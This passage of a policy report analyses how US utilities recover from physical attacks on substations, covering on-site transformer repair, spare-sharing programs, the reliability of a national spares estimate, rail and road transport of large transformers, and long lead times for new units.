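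This happened on a small scale in Moore County, where the attack caused more than 2,600 outages among members of the Randolph Electric Membership Corporation, a local cooperative. By Tuesday evening, three days after the shootings, the cooperative had built two new connecting lines and was rotating power among its members, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. The lines could not carry enough for everyone at once, but rotation let more people charge phones and warm their homes for part of the day.

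Temporary generators suit individual buildings better than towns. The North Hyde substation was supplying 96 MVA when it failed late in the evening. Replacing that supply would take about 50 two-megawatt diesel generators. At full output, they would burn around 160,000 gallons of fuel a day, enough to fill about 18 tanker trucks. A region that had lost several substations would need hundreds of generators and enough fuel deliveries to run them.

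At North Hyde, generators were most useful at a few large customers. Three data centers kept running on their own backup power. The distribution company asked them to remain disconnected, or to take no more than 1 megawatt, until the standby transformer was running again, which left more capacity for other customers. One of the small network companies hired generators because it did not know how long the outage would last.

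Household generators are more dangerous. At least seven people died as an indirect result of the Iberian blackout, three of them from carbon monoxide produced by emergency generators, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*.

### Deciding whether to repair a transformer on site

While operators work around the damage, engineers must decide what to do with each damaged transformer. They most need to know whether the fault reached the windings, core or main insulation. Besides testing the oil, they can measure the windings' resistance and turns ratio, or send signals of many frequencies through them and compare the response with an earlier record. A changed response suggests that a winding has shifted, even if nothing looks wrong from outside. If the results are unclear, the crew may drain some oil and inspect the interior through a hatch,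 while keeping moist air away from the paper insulation.

If all of these are sound, crews can usually repair the transformer where it stands. After an oil leak, they seal or replace the leaking part, draw out air and moisture with a vacuum pump and refill the tank with clean, dry oil. They let the oil settle and repeat the electrical tests. They then energize the transformer without load and watch it before connecting customers. Each repair usually takes days or weeks if the parts are available.

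The decision is harder when the damage is worse than a leak but less serious than a ruined winding, or when its extent is unclear, for example because the tank stood open in the rain or a test result is slightly outside the normal range. A transformer that fails after being re-energized can catch fire and damage nearby equipment. An owner with a compatible spare will probably not take that risk, but one facing a two-year wait for a replacement might run the transformer at reduced load.

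A repairable transformer can be out of service for anything from a day to several months. After the fire at North Hyde, the standby transformer was carrying load again at 02:22 on March 22, less than 27 hours after it went out of service. The neighboring transformer had a damaged bushing and burnt control wiring. National Grid planned to return it to service that summer, but it was still out on June 30, more than three months after the fire. The transformer that had caught fire could not be repaired, and the company planned to have a replacement running by early 2026.

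Restoration at Metcalf involved far more equipment and went faster. *PG&E Metcalf Incident and Substation Security*, a presentation by Fugere, an engineer at California's utility regulator, lists ten damaged transformers in the 500 kV yard, seven in the 230 kV yard and six damaged circuit breakers in the 115 kV yard. The substation lost 52,000 gallons of oil, and restoration cost about $15.4 million.

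Published damage counts for Metcalf differ partly because people count different things. There were 17 damaged transformers, or 23 damaged pieces of equipment including breakers. A bank of three single-phase transformers can also count as three transformers or as one. "Damaged" covers both a leaking radiator and a ruined winding, so far fewer transformers may need replacing than are counted as damaged.

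Most of the 17 transformers probably needed repair rather than replacement. Even if none of the $15.4 million went to the breakers and the oil, it comes to about $900,000 per transformer, while utilities told GAO that a new one can cost up to $10 million. Twenty-seven days was also too short for any factory to build 17 large transformers. If the same number had lost their windings, the substation might have needed years to recover fully.

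Repairs in Moore County took four days. On Monday, Duke warned that most customers might have to wait until Thursday for power. Crews worked around the clock, repairing some equipment in place, replacing the rest and bringing in mobile substation equipment. By Tuesday afternoon, they had restored power to about 10,000 customers. Duke finished the repairs on Wednesday, December 7, according to PBS's *Duke Energy repairs all equipment damaged in North Carolina weekend shooting* (2022). It then reconnected customers a few thousand at a time, and by 4 p.m. only 1,200 were still without power. ENR's *Duke restores power, hardens grid after substation attack* dates the reconnection to December 8, probably by mistake, since Duke's announcement appeared on the 7th.

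Duke would not disclose which equipment it replaced, so it is unclear whether the attack destroyed any large power transformers. If it did, Duke must have already owned substitutes or been able to borrow them.

### When many sites fail at once

Rerouting and overloading work very well up to a point, but beyond it they quickly fall short. The table shows how much of the total demand would go unmet as more substations fail in a hypothetical group of five, each serving 100 megawatts of demand with transformers that can carry 130. It assumes, optimistically, that the lines between the substations can carry power wherever it is needed.

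| Substations lost | Unmet demand at normal ratings | Unmet demand at 20 percent above ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | 22 percent | 6 percent |
| 3 | 48 percent | 38 percent |
| 4 | 74 percent | 69 percent |

Losing one substation has no effect on customers, as at Metcalf. After two losses, overloading the surviving transformers covers most of the shortfall, and rotating cuts of about an hour and a half a day would cover the rest. After three, more than a third of demand goes unmet even with every surviving transformer overloaded. Lines have limits too, so a real region could run short of power after fewer losses. The North Hyde cables reached capacity after a single substation failed, and the last customers got their power back partly because a neighboring substation still worked.

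Repairs also take longer when many sites are damaged, because the same specialists, oil-processing equipment, spare bushings and mobile substations have to serve all of them. If ten substations suffered damage like Metcalf's and there were specialists and equipment for only two at a time, the last two would be ready after 135 days. Utilities normally lend each other crews and equipment after storms, but a utility that has been attacked, or expects to be, may keep its own.

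Restarting a blacked-out grid is less affected by the size of the blackout, because regions can build islands at the same time. The main drawback of a larger blackout is that less outside help is available. Spain could draw on power from France and Morocco within hours, which would have been impossible if the blackout had spread to them. Recovery from an AI-enabled attack that switched off a very large area but destroyed little would therefore probably resemble the Iberian recovery, but with more manual work and a slower pace. If the attack also destroyed transformers at several sites, operators could restart most of the grid in the first days but still have districts that the surviving lines could not fully supply.

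The order of repairs then matters a lot. In the example with two substations lost, repairing either one ends the shortage, and repairing the other only restores the safety margin. Crews should therefore start with the repair that will reconnect the most people soonest, which may not be at the largest or most badly damaged site. A small substation that is a town's only supply could come before a much larger one that power can be routed around, even though the larger one would rank higher in studies of substations' importance to the whole system.

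## Finding a spare transformer that fits

Once engineers have ruled out repairing a transformer on site, its owner looks for an existing one to replace it, usually starting at the damaged substation and working outward.

The nearest candidate is a spare in the same yard. Utilities told GAO that they keep "hot" spares, which are running but redundant, and "cold" spares, which they store at the substation or in a central yard. A hot spare can take over within seconds, as the standby transformer at North Hyde did. Crews have to put a cold one in position, fill it with oil and test it. Some utilities can also take a transformer from a less important substation, though that site then loses its own safety margin. The next options are neighboring utilities and sharing programs. The owner should also order a new transformer straight away, because the stock of spares will be one short until it arrives.

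PJM operates the transmission grid in all or part of 13 states. Its *Spare Equipment Philosophy for Bulk Electric System Facilities & Interfaces*, a draft with edits from 2025, tells equipment owners not to rely on another party, even the manufacturer, for an immediate spare. An owner with a direct replacement in stock should aim to have it working in 30 to 60 days.

### What has to match

Engineers check the voltages first. The ratio between a transformer's two voltages is fixed, except that a tap changer can usually adjust it by about 10 percent either way. A 345-to-138 kV spare therefore cannot serve a site that needs 345 to 115 kV, because 115 is 17 percent below 138. To run alongside other transformers on the network, the spare must also have the same phase shift as they do, which is the difference in timing between the currents on its two sides.

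The power rating doesn't have to match as closely. A 200 MVA spare at a site with a peak demand of 300 MVA can still supply everyone for much of the year. On the days of highest demand, operators could overload it to 240 MVA for a few hours and ration electricity to cover the shortfall.

Impedance is harder to judge. Engineers express it as the percentage of normal voltage needed to drive full rated current through a transformer whose output is short-circuited. Suppose a surviving transformer with an impedance of 12 percent runs in parallel with a spare that has 8 percent, and each is rated at 300 MVA. More current flows through the lower impedance, so the spare carries 60 percent of the load. It reaches its limit when the pair is carrying 500 MVA, which is 100 MVA less than their combined rating.

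A low impedance also allows a larger fault current. Ignoring the impedance of the rest of the grid, a short circuit at the output could draw 12.5 times the normal current through the spare but only 8.3 times through the original. Breakers that can interrupt up to ten times the normal current would therefore be adequate for the original but not for the spare. If the spare will run alone, engineers can ignore load sharing, but they still have to check the breakers and reset the relays.

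Finally, the spare has to stand on the existing foundation, fit inside the walls and oil containment, and have its bushings where the conductors can reach them. Crews can often extend a foundation or build new connections, so a poor physical fit usually delays the replacement but doesn't prevent it.

*Assessment of Large Power Transformer Risk Mitigation Strategies*, a 2016 study by the consultancy ICF for the Department of Energy, describes a scoring method used by Wattstock, a company that proposed to rent out spares. Wattstock scored each pairing of a spare with a site on voltage, delivery time and size. It then repeatedly removed the best spare and recalculated to see how quickly the matches got worse. This second step is more useful for planning for an attack on many sites, because the first few replacements use up the best matches.

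### Programs for sharing spares

Four American programs help utilities find transformers they do not own. The membership figures below come from GAO's 2023 comparison, and the information on how STEP and Grid Assurance have been used comes from the Department of Energy's July 2024 report.

| Program | Members | Trigger | Duty to supply | Adds spares? | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare Transformer Equipment Program (STEP) | 57 owners, March 2023 | Terrorism and a presidential declaration | Binding contract | Some | Never, as of July 2024 |
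| SpareConnect | 120 owners, March 2023 | Any emergency or non-routine failure | None | No | GAO gives no count |
| RESTORE | 18 companies with 40 utilities, October 2022 | Catastrophe or physical attack that cuts off customers or affects grid stability | Members offer listed equipment for sale | Mainly shares existing ones | GAO gives no count |
| Grid Assurance | 31 companies, March 2023 | Subscriber declares a listed event | Company supplies subscribers | Yes | No transformer supplied, as of July 2024 |

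The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned utilities, started the Spare Transformer Equipment Program (STEP) in 2006. Each member signs a contract to keep a set capacity of spares in every voltage class it joins. The amount depends on the member's size and on its own estimate of what it would need after losing its five most critical substations in that class. When a member sells a spare, it chooses whether to charge the transformer's book value or its replacement cost, and the buyer also pays for loading, transport and tax. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and state regulators approved these sales in advance. Members hold a drill every summer.

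STEP did add some transformers. When it was founded, members had to buy 21 to 31 of the roughly 70 to 105 they needed across nine voltage classes, according to ICF. They had to buy 3 to 5 of the 10 to 15 needed in the 500-to-230 kV class, but 7 to 9 of the 10 to 15 needed in the 230-to-69 kV class. Seventeen utilities shared the 500-to-230 kV class, so it had less than one spare per utility. None of the original classes was for generator step-up transformers. The pool has grown since, but its design still suits a severe attack on one member better than a moderate attack on all of them.

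STEP's trigger for sharing transformers is also narrow. In 2016, members had to share only after a coordinated act of "deliberate, documented terrorism" had destroyed or disabled a transmission substation and the president had declared an emergency. GAO's 2023 account of the trigger also includes a declared "grid security emergency", a legal category created in 2015 that covers cyberattacks. Neither the Metcalf attack nor the Moore County attack led to a transfer under STEP.

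These rules could be hard to apply to an AI-enabled attack. Investigators may argue for months about who was responsible, as they did after the attack in Poland, and sabotage by a foreign government may not clearly count as terrorism. The president could declare an emergency long before investigators agree. Members can share spares voluntarily in the meantime, though some of those sales might need new approval from regulators.

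SpareConnect puts a utility in touch with others that use the same voltages, but it has no central list of spares. The utilities then negotiate, and neither side has to agree to a deal. This probably works well after an ordinary failure, when a utility with a spare has little reason to refuse, but after an attack on several utilities it may want to keep the spare for itself.

Southern Company founded RESTORE (Regional Equipment Sharing for Transmission Outage Restoration) in 2016 with the Tennessee Valley Authority and utilities in Kentucky and Pennsylvania. Participants can buy one another's spares without waiting for the president. They do need regulators' permission, so their *Joint Application for Prior Authorization* asked FERC to approve the sales in advance. In Kentucky, where utilities need state approval to buy or sell equipment worth more than $1 million, the regulator agreed to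 pre-approve emergency transfers by four utilities (Work Truck, 2018).

Grid Assurance buys transformers and keeps them in two warehouses for utilities that pay a subscription. Subscribers declare their own emergencies, and qualifying events include cyberattacks, physical attacks, earthquakes and severe weather. In 2016, the company expected to stock at least 100 transformers costing $2 million to $10 million each, but its current stock may differ.

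The 31 subscribers are also less varied than they might appear. NEMA's *Increasing On-Shore, On-Hand Supply of Transmission Equipment* (2018), from the electrical manufacturers' trade association, counted 31 participating utilities, all affiliates of a handful of parent companies. The department gave the same number in July 2024, so the program seems to have attracted few new subscribers in six years.

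Neither STEP nor Grid Assurance has yet delivered a transformer in an emergency. This is no evidence that they would fail, since a reserve for rare disasters should sit idle most of the time.

ICF also described a North American Electric Reliability Corporation database in which 34 organizations had listed 178 spares by February 2016, including generator step-up transformers. Owners were not required to share them. GAO's 2023 list of examples includes neither this database nor Wattstock, so their current status is unclear. Adding the 178 spares to the transformers in STEP could count some twice, because utilities often join several programs and may list the same transformer in more than one.

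### Adding spares and sharing them

Sharing spare transformers helps most when losses are concentrated at a few utilities. Suppose ten utilities each own one spare, and the spares are interchangeable. If an attack destroys three transformers at one utility, sharing lets it replace all three instead of one. But if the attack destroys three at every utility, they need 30 transformers and have only ten spares, whether or not they share. If AI mainly lets attackers hit more sites at once, sharing will protect utilities less, and only additional spares can compensate.

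Grid Assurance adds spares, provided its subscribers do not reduce their own stocks in response. Individual utilities also add spares when they buy more transformers than they currently need. PJM has sometimes directed owners to do this, using estimates of transformer condition, disaster risk and cost. According to ICF, that process had led to the purchase of seven spares by May 2014.

In the most recent change, a reliability standard known as TPL-001-5 requires planners to study what would happen if a transformer or other major equipment with a lead time of a year or more were unavailable because its owner had no suitable spare. PJM (2026) asked owners to list each piece of long-lead equipment without a suitable spare, and its substation, by May 15, 2026. Planners then simulate the grid without that equipment, first with everything else working and then with certain single failures.

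The requirements that PJM quotes call for a study, which should expose places where one missing spare would leave the grid fragile for years, but they do not require owners to buy anything. The study also assumes that only one piece of equipment is already missing and one more fails, which is much less severe than an attack on a dozen substations.

### The 116 percent figure

The main evidence that the United States has enough spares comes from a 2016 analysis led by Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Addressing Security and Reliability Concerns of Large Power Transformers* lists the other participants as the University of Tennessee, Sandia National Laboratories, the Electric Power Research Institute and the utility Dominion Virginia Power. The team removed substations one at a time from a model of the grid to see how much each mattered. In the highest voltage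 tier, it judged 17 percent of substations crucial, and these held 28 percent of the tier's transformers. Reported spares equaled 116 percent of the transformers in those substations.

This seems to mean that the country could lose every transformer in every crucial substation of that tier and still have some spares left. No attack on record has come close to destroying that many. Many substations could also supply all their customers with only some of their transformers replaced. The figure is reassuring as a sign that American utilities hold a substantial stock of spares.

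It also implies a surprisingly large stock for such expensive machines. If the crucial substations hold 28 percent of the tier's transformers and spares equal 116 percent of that number, there is about one spare for every three transformers in service. Owners may have counted hot spares, which already provide part of the grid's safety margin, or old transformers they kept after replacing them.

Even if every spare works, particular classes can have shortages that a national total doesn't show. This example uses invented numbers that add up to the same 116 percent.

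| Voltage class | Transformers destroyed | Spares | Transformers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| D | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 116 | 86 |

In this hypothetical example, 14 sites would have no replacement while 30 spares went unused. Differences in impedance and size within each voltage class would leave even more sites without a spare that fits. The Spare Transformer Equipment Program (STEP) is based on the expectation that transformers in the same voltage class are generally interchangeable. Its early shortages show that real stocks can be as uneven as those in the example.

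Some spares stand beside the transformers they back up, where one fire, flood or attack could destroy both. If more than 14 percent of the spares were lost this way, the remainder would fall below 100 percent even with perfect matching. PJM advises owners to consider this danger when they choose where to store spares. But a spare in the same yard is the quickest to install after an ordinary failure, because it doesn't have to travel from a distant warehouse.

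A more basic problem is that the team removed substations one at a time. If either of a city's two substations can supply it alone, neither counts as crucial, though losing both would black out the city. The method is understandable because there are too many combinations to test them all. A grid with 1,000 substations has about 500,000 possible pairs and more than 8 trillion groups of five. But an attack on many sites could make far more substations crucial than the ranking suggests. If the crucial substations held 40 percent of the tier's transformers instead of 28 percent, the same stock of spares would cover only 81 percent of those transformers.

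The ranking also dates from 2016. The department recounted spare inventories in 2023 but did not update the list of crucial substations. New power plants, retirements and large new customers such as data centers can change which substations matter most. The figure covers only the highest voltages, so it leaves out the smaller substations that may be a town's only supply.

The 116 percent figure is therefore reasonable evidence that the country could replace a handful of its highest-voltage transformers, especially if they belong to large utilities, but weak evidence that it could replace dozens lost at once. A better test would assume a particular set of losses, assign each spare to a site it fits, and count the sites left without one.

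### Smaller utilities

The department's July 2024 report describes access to spares more favorably than GAO did a year earlier. GAO interviewed officials at ten utilities, and none of the cooperatives or municipal utilities among them took part in the sharing programs. Some worried about the cost and paperwork, and others did not know the programs existed. These utilities relied on informal arrangements with neighboring utilities, which mostly covered sending repair crews.

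A small utility may be unable to borrow a spare transformer because it has none to lend. STEP and SpareConnect both require participants to own equipment already, and GAO found that some utilities that cannot afford a spare run transformers critical to the wider grid. Others doubted that regulators or their own members would let them recover the cost from customers. The fees are a small part of the problem. In 2016, STEP cost $10,000 to join and $7,500 a year.

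GAO warned that its interviews cannot be generalized, so they do not show how many small utilities lack access to spares. The department's national total does not show this either. Large utilities probably own most of the spares, so even if the total is large, hundreds of cooperatives could have no right to any of them. In March 2016, STEP's members served about 67 percent of American electricity customers, so about a third were served by utilities outside the program.

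In 2017, the department recommended finding out what technical help and incentives small utilities needed to join. Six years later, its officials could not tell GAO what they had done about it. They promised a plan, but in May 2026 GAO still listed the recommendation as open, with no target date. By then, the department had brought utilities and manufacturers together to identify common equipment and was developing a website to share the results. Pereira also lists an "interchangeability matrix" among the department's current projects. The website and matrix could help a small utility find out which spares would fit, but the utility would still need the right to use one.

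That right matters most after a widespread attack. A cooperative that loses its only large transformer on an ordinary day may well get help from its neighbors. If the neighbors have also lost transformers, or have promised their spares to other members of a program, the cooperative will probably have to rely on a mobile substation or a temporary line until a new transformer arrives.

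## Moving and installing a replacement

A compatible spare in storage usually needs three to four weeks of work before it can carry load at another substation, according to the Department of Energy's July 2024 report on large transformers. This estimate assumes a cleared route, a suitable vehicle and an available crew. Utilities have often taken two or three months, and permissions and transport account for much of the difference.

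### From storage to service

The department allows 3 to 10 days for the journey. The other times in this table are illustrative and add up to roughly the department's total.

| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| Drain the oil, remove the fittings and seal the tank | 3 |
| Haul the transformer to the site | 3 to 10 |
| Inspect it and set it on the foundation | 1 |
| Assemble it and test the wiring | 6 |
| Apply vacuum | 2 |
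| Fill it with oil | 1 |
| Let the oil settle | 3 |
| Run the final tests and energize it | 2 |
| Total | 21 to 28 |

Crews drain the transformer's oil to make it lighter. If oil makes up a fifth of the weight, a 300-ton transformer holds about 60 tons, or 16,000 gallons. They also remove the bushings, radiators and conservator, which could break or strike a bridge. They fill the tank with dry air or nitrogen at slight pressure to keep damp air away from the paper insulation, and attach a recorder that logs jolts. Owners who store their spares already drained can skip some of these steps.

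When the transformer arrives, the crew reads the shock recorder and tests the core and windings. *Transport, installation and commissioning of power transformers* warns that shocks during transit or unloading can damage critical components, and it is much better to find a shifted winding before a week of assembly than after it. Crews often move the transformer onto its foundation with hydraulic jacks and slide rails, so they don't need a very large crane.

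Moisture enters the tank whenever a hatch is open during assembly, so rain can stop the work. After assembly, vacuum pumps draw air and moisture out of the tank and insulation, which takes longer if the tank has been open for a long time. The crew lets in hot, filtered oil while the tank is still under vacuum, so the oil soaks into the paper insulation without trapping air. Any remaining bubbles need time to rise or dissolve. If operators energize the spare too soon, an arc through a bubble could destroy it.

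The final tests check the connections, the insulation and the relays that will protect the transformer. *Transformer Installation Procedure* (2013), used by the utility PacifiCorp, calls for baseline tests on relocated transformers as well as new ones, because the move may have damaged a transformer that worked at its old site. Operators then energize the transformer without load, as they would after a repair.

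While the spare is traveling, a second crew can remove the failed transformer, clean up spilled oil, alter the foundation, test the control cables and process the new oil. But workers have to draw a vacuum in the new transformer, fill it with oil and let the oil settle, in that order. These steps take six days in the table, and more workers would barely shorten them. Doubling the shifts during assembly might save three days out of 28. A training seminar by the manufacturer Prolec GE Waukesha (2024) therefore starts with a site installation plan, which should assign the tasks before the transformer arrives.

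An emergency at Churchill Falls, a hydroelectric station in eastern Canada, shows how much time an owner can save on site. After a generator step-up transformer failed there, the manufacturer had about 25 days to replace it, although earlier replacements had ordinarily taken more than eight weeks. ABB's *Complex, record-time, emergency transformer replacement ensures Nalcor's power supply commitments* reports that technicians left for the site the next day, and that the company rearranged other jobs to free a second crew so work could continue around the clock. The crews had to dismantle the old transformer in a tunnel before hauling it out. ABB is describing its own success, but its account suggests that ordinary replacements take so long partly because nobody needs them sooner. The second crew was available only because its other work could wait, which might not be true after an attack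 on many substations.

### Rail, road and barge

Railroads carry many of the heaviest transformers. HLI Rail & Rigging's *North American Transport Logistics* (2013), a presentation by a company that moves transformers, calls rail the cheapest method in every case and the first one to consider. Most rail cars cannot carry more than 200,000 pounds, or 100 tons, so large transformers need special cars that spread the weight over many axles. The best known is the Schnabel car, which has two halves and suspends the transformer between them. Some Schnabel cars can shift the load up, down or sideways to get past an obstacle.

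The department's July 2024 report counted about three rail cars of the largest size in North America. The Association of American Railroads' *Recommended Operating Practices for "Schnabel" and Other Special Cars* (2012) has a list, revised in August 2026, that supports this figure but also includes many smaller cars. Of the 36 listed cars with 16 or more axles, one has 36 axles and two have 22. These are probably the three that the department meant. Another 16 cars have 18 or 20 axles, and 17 have 16.

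Most large transformers can travel on something smaller than the three biggest cars. A typical 16-axle car on the list has a limit of 1,144,000 pounds, including its own weight. If the car weighed 400,000 pounds, it could carry about 370 tons, which is more than most large transformers weigh even before crews drain them. But a tall transformer that would fit under a bridge on a Schnabel car may not fit under it on a flat one. Only eight of the 36 cars appear to be Schnabels. In *Hulking transformers prove a challenge for vulnerable grid*, Sobczak and Behr (2015) put the number of Schnabels in North America at about 30, but they may have included other heavy cars.

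These cars also move slowly. When loaded, cars with 16 or more axles travel only in special trains, and most of those with 18 or more are limited to 25 miles per hour. The 36-axle car is limited to 15 miles per hour when loaded and 25 when empty. At 15 miles per hour, a thousand-mile trip takes almost three days of continuous running, and the car must then return before it can carry another transformer.

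Few substations have their own rail siding, so most transformers finish the journey by road. The haulage company Omega Morgan took three days to move a 474,500-pound transformer from a siding to its foundation. For another move, crews bolted together 24-wheel modules to make a 336-wheel trailer, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. On such a trailer, a 400-ton transformer would put about 2,400 pounds on each wheel, plus a share of the trailer's own weight. Spreading the weight protects the pavement, but a bridge long enough to hold the whole trailer still has to support the full load.

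Barges can carry transformers that are too heavy or bulky for the railroads if there is a landing near the site. BNSF Logistics' *844k Pound Transformer* (2023) describes a 422-ton transformer that went by barge from New Orleans to a landing near a power plant, where it was rolled off and taken the rest of the way by road. The barge avoided a long overland journey, but engineers still had to survey the roads and review the bridges. Permits were harder to get because the plant was near a county line, and planners had to work with several counties as well as the state.

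### Waiting for permission

Route clearance can take nine months, according to the department's July 2024 report. That is about ten times as long as the rest of the job, because each railroad has to check the load's exact shape and weight against every tunnel, bridge and curve on its part of the route. A fitting that sticks out too far, or a late change to the load, can stop the car from moving.

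According to HLI, railroads have to clear any load wider than 10 feet 6 inches or heavier than 220,000 pounds. If the load is wider than 13 feet, weighs 500,000 pounds or more, or needs a Schnabel car, they also check whether they have the trains and staff to move it. The two reviews take an estimated 30 to 45 days. The shipper then agrees on a price and signs a contract for the track where it will load or unload. Only then can it order the car, which it must do at least six to eight weeks before loading. Done in sequence, the reviews and the car order take 10 to 14 weeks. HLI's figures are from 2013 and are for ordinary business, and a railroad would presumably move faster in an emergency.

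In most states, routine oversize loads can travel by road without a route survey or bridge analysis, according to the National Academies' *Multi-State, Multimodal, Oversize/Overweight Transportation*, but the largest loads go through more steps, and each takes longer. States also prefer different trailers, so a haulier may have to transfer the transformer to another trailer at a state line.

In 2015, MidAmerican Energy, an Iowa utility, had to replace an aging 450,000-pound transformer and used the job as a timed exercise to measure how much of this delay it could avoid. The replacement took 45 days instead of the usual three months. Its chief executive, William Fehrman, credited good teams at every handoff and knowing well in advance what they would be moving. A utility surprised by an attack would lack that advance knowledge unless it had already planned the route. Forty-five days is in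 the middle of PJM's target of 30 to 60 days, which assumes that owners have already planned the route or can get permits within about two weeks. It does not account for damage to firewalls, foundations and neighboring equipment, which is common after a fire or explosion.

The department's estimate of three to four weeks is therefore reasonable for a well-prepared owner with a short or familiar route. Two or three months is more realistic for an unprepared owner with a very heavy transformer, and it could take longer. Homeland Security Today gives 8 to 12 weeks as typical, compared with less than six days in a 2012 test of RecX, a transformer designed for fast deployment.

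### Twenty replacements at once

After an attack, twenty owners might all want rail cars and crews in the same week to move replacement transformers. Twenty would not be many over an ordinary year. American buyers acquired around 14 large transformers a week in 2019, and HLI alone delivered and set more than 520 transformers in 2012, though many were probably smaller. But the movers had months to arrange each of those jobs, and the sites were spread across the country and the year.

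The table shows how long twenty replacements would take with different numbers of rail cars and crews, if railroads and states have already cleared every route. A car takes two weeks to collect and deliver a transformer and another week to return, and a crew with its oil-processing equipment spends two weeks at each site.

| Suitable rail cars | Crews | Weeks until the last transformer is in service |
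|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 7 |
| 10 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 10 | 22 |
| 3 | 4 | 22 |

With ten cars and four crews, transformers arrive faster than the crews can assemble them. With only three cars, the crews wait for transformers, and hiring six more crews would not speed up the work. The shortage would also be of cars if all twenty transformers were so large that only the three biggest cars could carry them, but that is an extreme case because few transformers are that large.

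For a more ordinary mix of transformers, specialist crews and oil-processing rigs would probably run out before rail cars, because some transformers can travel by road or barge but all of them need vacuum and oil. General utility workers are much less scarce. *National Electricity Emergency Response Capabilities* (Folga, McLamore and colleagues, 2016) reports that the American electric industry employed about 133,000 line workers in May 2015, but most of them are trained to repair lines, not to assemble a large transformer.

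Utilities may also be counting on the same crews. Suppose six utilities each have an emergency contract with the same company, which has four crews. Their plans list 24 crews in total, but only four exist. Each plan would work in a drill at one utility but fail if all six needed help at once. The same can happen with cranes and heavy trailers.

Suitable rail cars are already scarce at times. In a presentation to railroad clearance specialists, Hitachi Energy (2024) reported trouble shipping several transformers at once because so few cars have 16 or more axles. Its transformers, built for direct-current lines, are unusually large. It also found that railroads differ in how they schedule special trains and refuse them at certain times, such as the holiday season. Railroads could lift that restriction in an emergency, but they could not quickly build more cars.

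A 2015 exercise run by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation led to a similar conclusion. Scott Aaronson of the Edison Electric Institute told Sobczak and Behr that there would have been enough spare transformers even in the exercise's extreme scenario, but that the ability to move them and re-engineer the grid under pressure still needed work. The exercise lasted only two days, so it could not test a queue that would last for months.

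A widespread blackout would slow the moves further. Trains run on diesel, but signals need electricity. The railroad CSX planned to operate as it does on rural lines with few or no signals, which would keep trains moving, but probably more slowly. Crews would also need fuel, lodging and working phones.

If AI let attackers reach more sites, this queue would grow, and owners near the back could wait months even with compatible spares. Defenders might use AI to check a transformer's dimensions against thousands of possible routes.

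### Shortening the wait

Clearing routes in advance saves the most time for the least money. An owner needs to study only the routes to each substation from the spares that fit it well. With 10 spares and 40 substations there are 400 possible pairs, but if each substation has two spares that fit well, the owner needs to study only 80. PJM recommends reviewing transport plans for the largest equipment every five years. That may not be often enough for some routes, since a bridge's weight limit can drop at any time and Hitachi has found that the space available for large loads on North American railroads seems to be shrinking.

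States can also agree on emergency permits beforehand. Folga and colleagues note that governments can waive limits on weight and drivers' hours and provide escorts in severe emergencies. Even with a waiver, engineers still have to check that bridges can hold the load. When a transformer fails near the season of highest demand, PJM advises owners to ask legislators and state officials for faster permits. That should work well for one owner, but less well if many ask at once.

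Utilities could buy heavy rail cars together or pay for priority on existing ones. Manufacturers already own several, including two of the three largest. A car kept for emergencies would stand idle most of the time, so sharing makes more sense than each utility buying its own. In the example with three cars, adding three more would cut the time for twenty replacements from 22 weeks to 13. Beyond a certain number of cars, utilities would do better to spend the money on crews and oil-processing rigs, or on contracts that guarantee a crew even when other customers want it.

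Storing a spare near the site where it will most likely be used can avoid the need for rail transport. A warehouse 20 miles away, outside the site's floodplain and connected to it by a road that engineers have already checked, keeps the haul short without exposing the spare to the same dangers as one stored in the same yard. The bushings, radiators and other fittings should be stored there too, because the spare cannot go into service without them.

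Spares are spread unevenly across the country. Folga and colleagues counted about 3,000 in 2016, probably including many below 100 MVA. One reliability region held 28 percent of the spares, while two others held only 1 or 2 percent each. Owners in a region with few spares may have to bring one across several states, so they benefit most from clearing long routes in advance.

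## Ordering a new transformer: lead times, factories and core steel

An owner with no compatible spare has to buy a new transformer, which in 2026 usually takes two to four years. Building and testing it probably takes only about half a year. For most of the remaining time, the order waits for a place in the factory's schedule or for steel and parts. An emergency buyer can therefore save much more time by moving up the queue than by paying a factory to work faster.

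### From specification to shipment

The buyer starts with a specification, which sets the voltages, rating, impedance, acceptable energy losses, and the largest size and weight that movers can get to the site. After a disaster, the old transformer's drawings can supply most of this. Manufacturers then bid for the order. The winner's engineers design the core, windings and cooling, order the parts that take longest to arrive, and send the buyer drawings to approve. Because factories build few transformers to each design, most orders need at least some new engineering.

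The order also needs a production slot, a period when the factory's winding machines, drying ovens and test bay are reserved for it. When the slot comes up, workers stack the core and wind the coils, then dry, assemble and test the transformer. If it fails a test, they may have to take it apart, which can also delay the orders behind it.

The table below compares an order that takes 50 weeks, roughly the average in 2021, with one that takes 128 weeks, the average for power transformers in mid-2025. Both averages come from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. The first appears in *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft from the National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), which advises the president. The second appears in Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. The breakdown is illustrative.

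| Stage | Weeks in 2021 | Weeks in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Design and approval of drawings | 16 | 16 |
| Waiting for a slot, steel and parts | 4 | 82 |
| Core and windings | 12 | 12 |
| Drying and assembly | 8 | 8 |
| Tests | 3 | 3 |
| Preparation and shipping | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 50 | 128 |

The example attributes the whole increase in lead time to waiting, which is roughly right if winding and drying a coil takes as long as it did in 2021. A shortage of skilled workers may have slowed some factories, however. Even if extra shifts halved the 23 weeks of factory work, the 2025 order would still take more than 116 weeks.

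A missing part can delay a transformer even when the factory has a free slot. In Power Magazine's *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* (2026), Bahadir Basdere, who runs the German bushing maker Trench Group, says the wait for bushings is up to two years, depending on voltage and specification, compared with up to five months in 2014. If a manufacturer orders bushings with a two-year wait when it finishes the design in week 16, they arrive in week 120. Some manufacturers now reserve bushing capacity early to avoid this. Basdere says the main bottleneck is in specialty components, particularly insulators, so the wait for a transformer partly depends on the companies that supply insulators to bushing makers.

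### How long buyers wait

Published lead times for transformers range from 18 months to five years. They mostly describe different things.

| Date | Equipment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Transformers | Months |
| 2021 | Transformers, average | About 50 weeks |
| 2024 | Transformers, average | 120 weeks |
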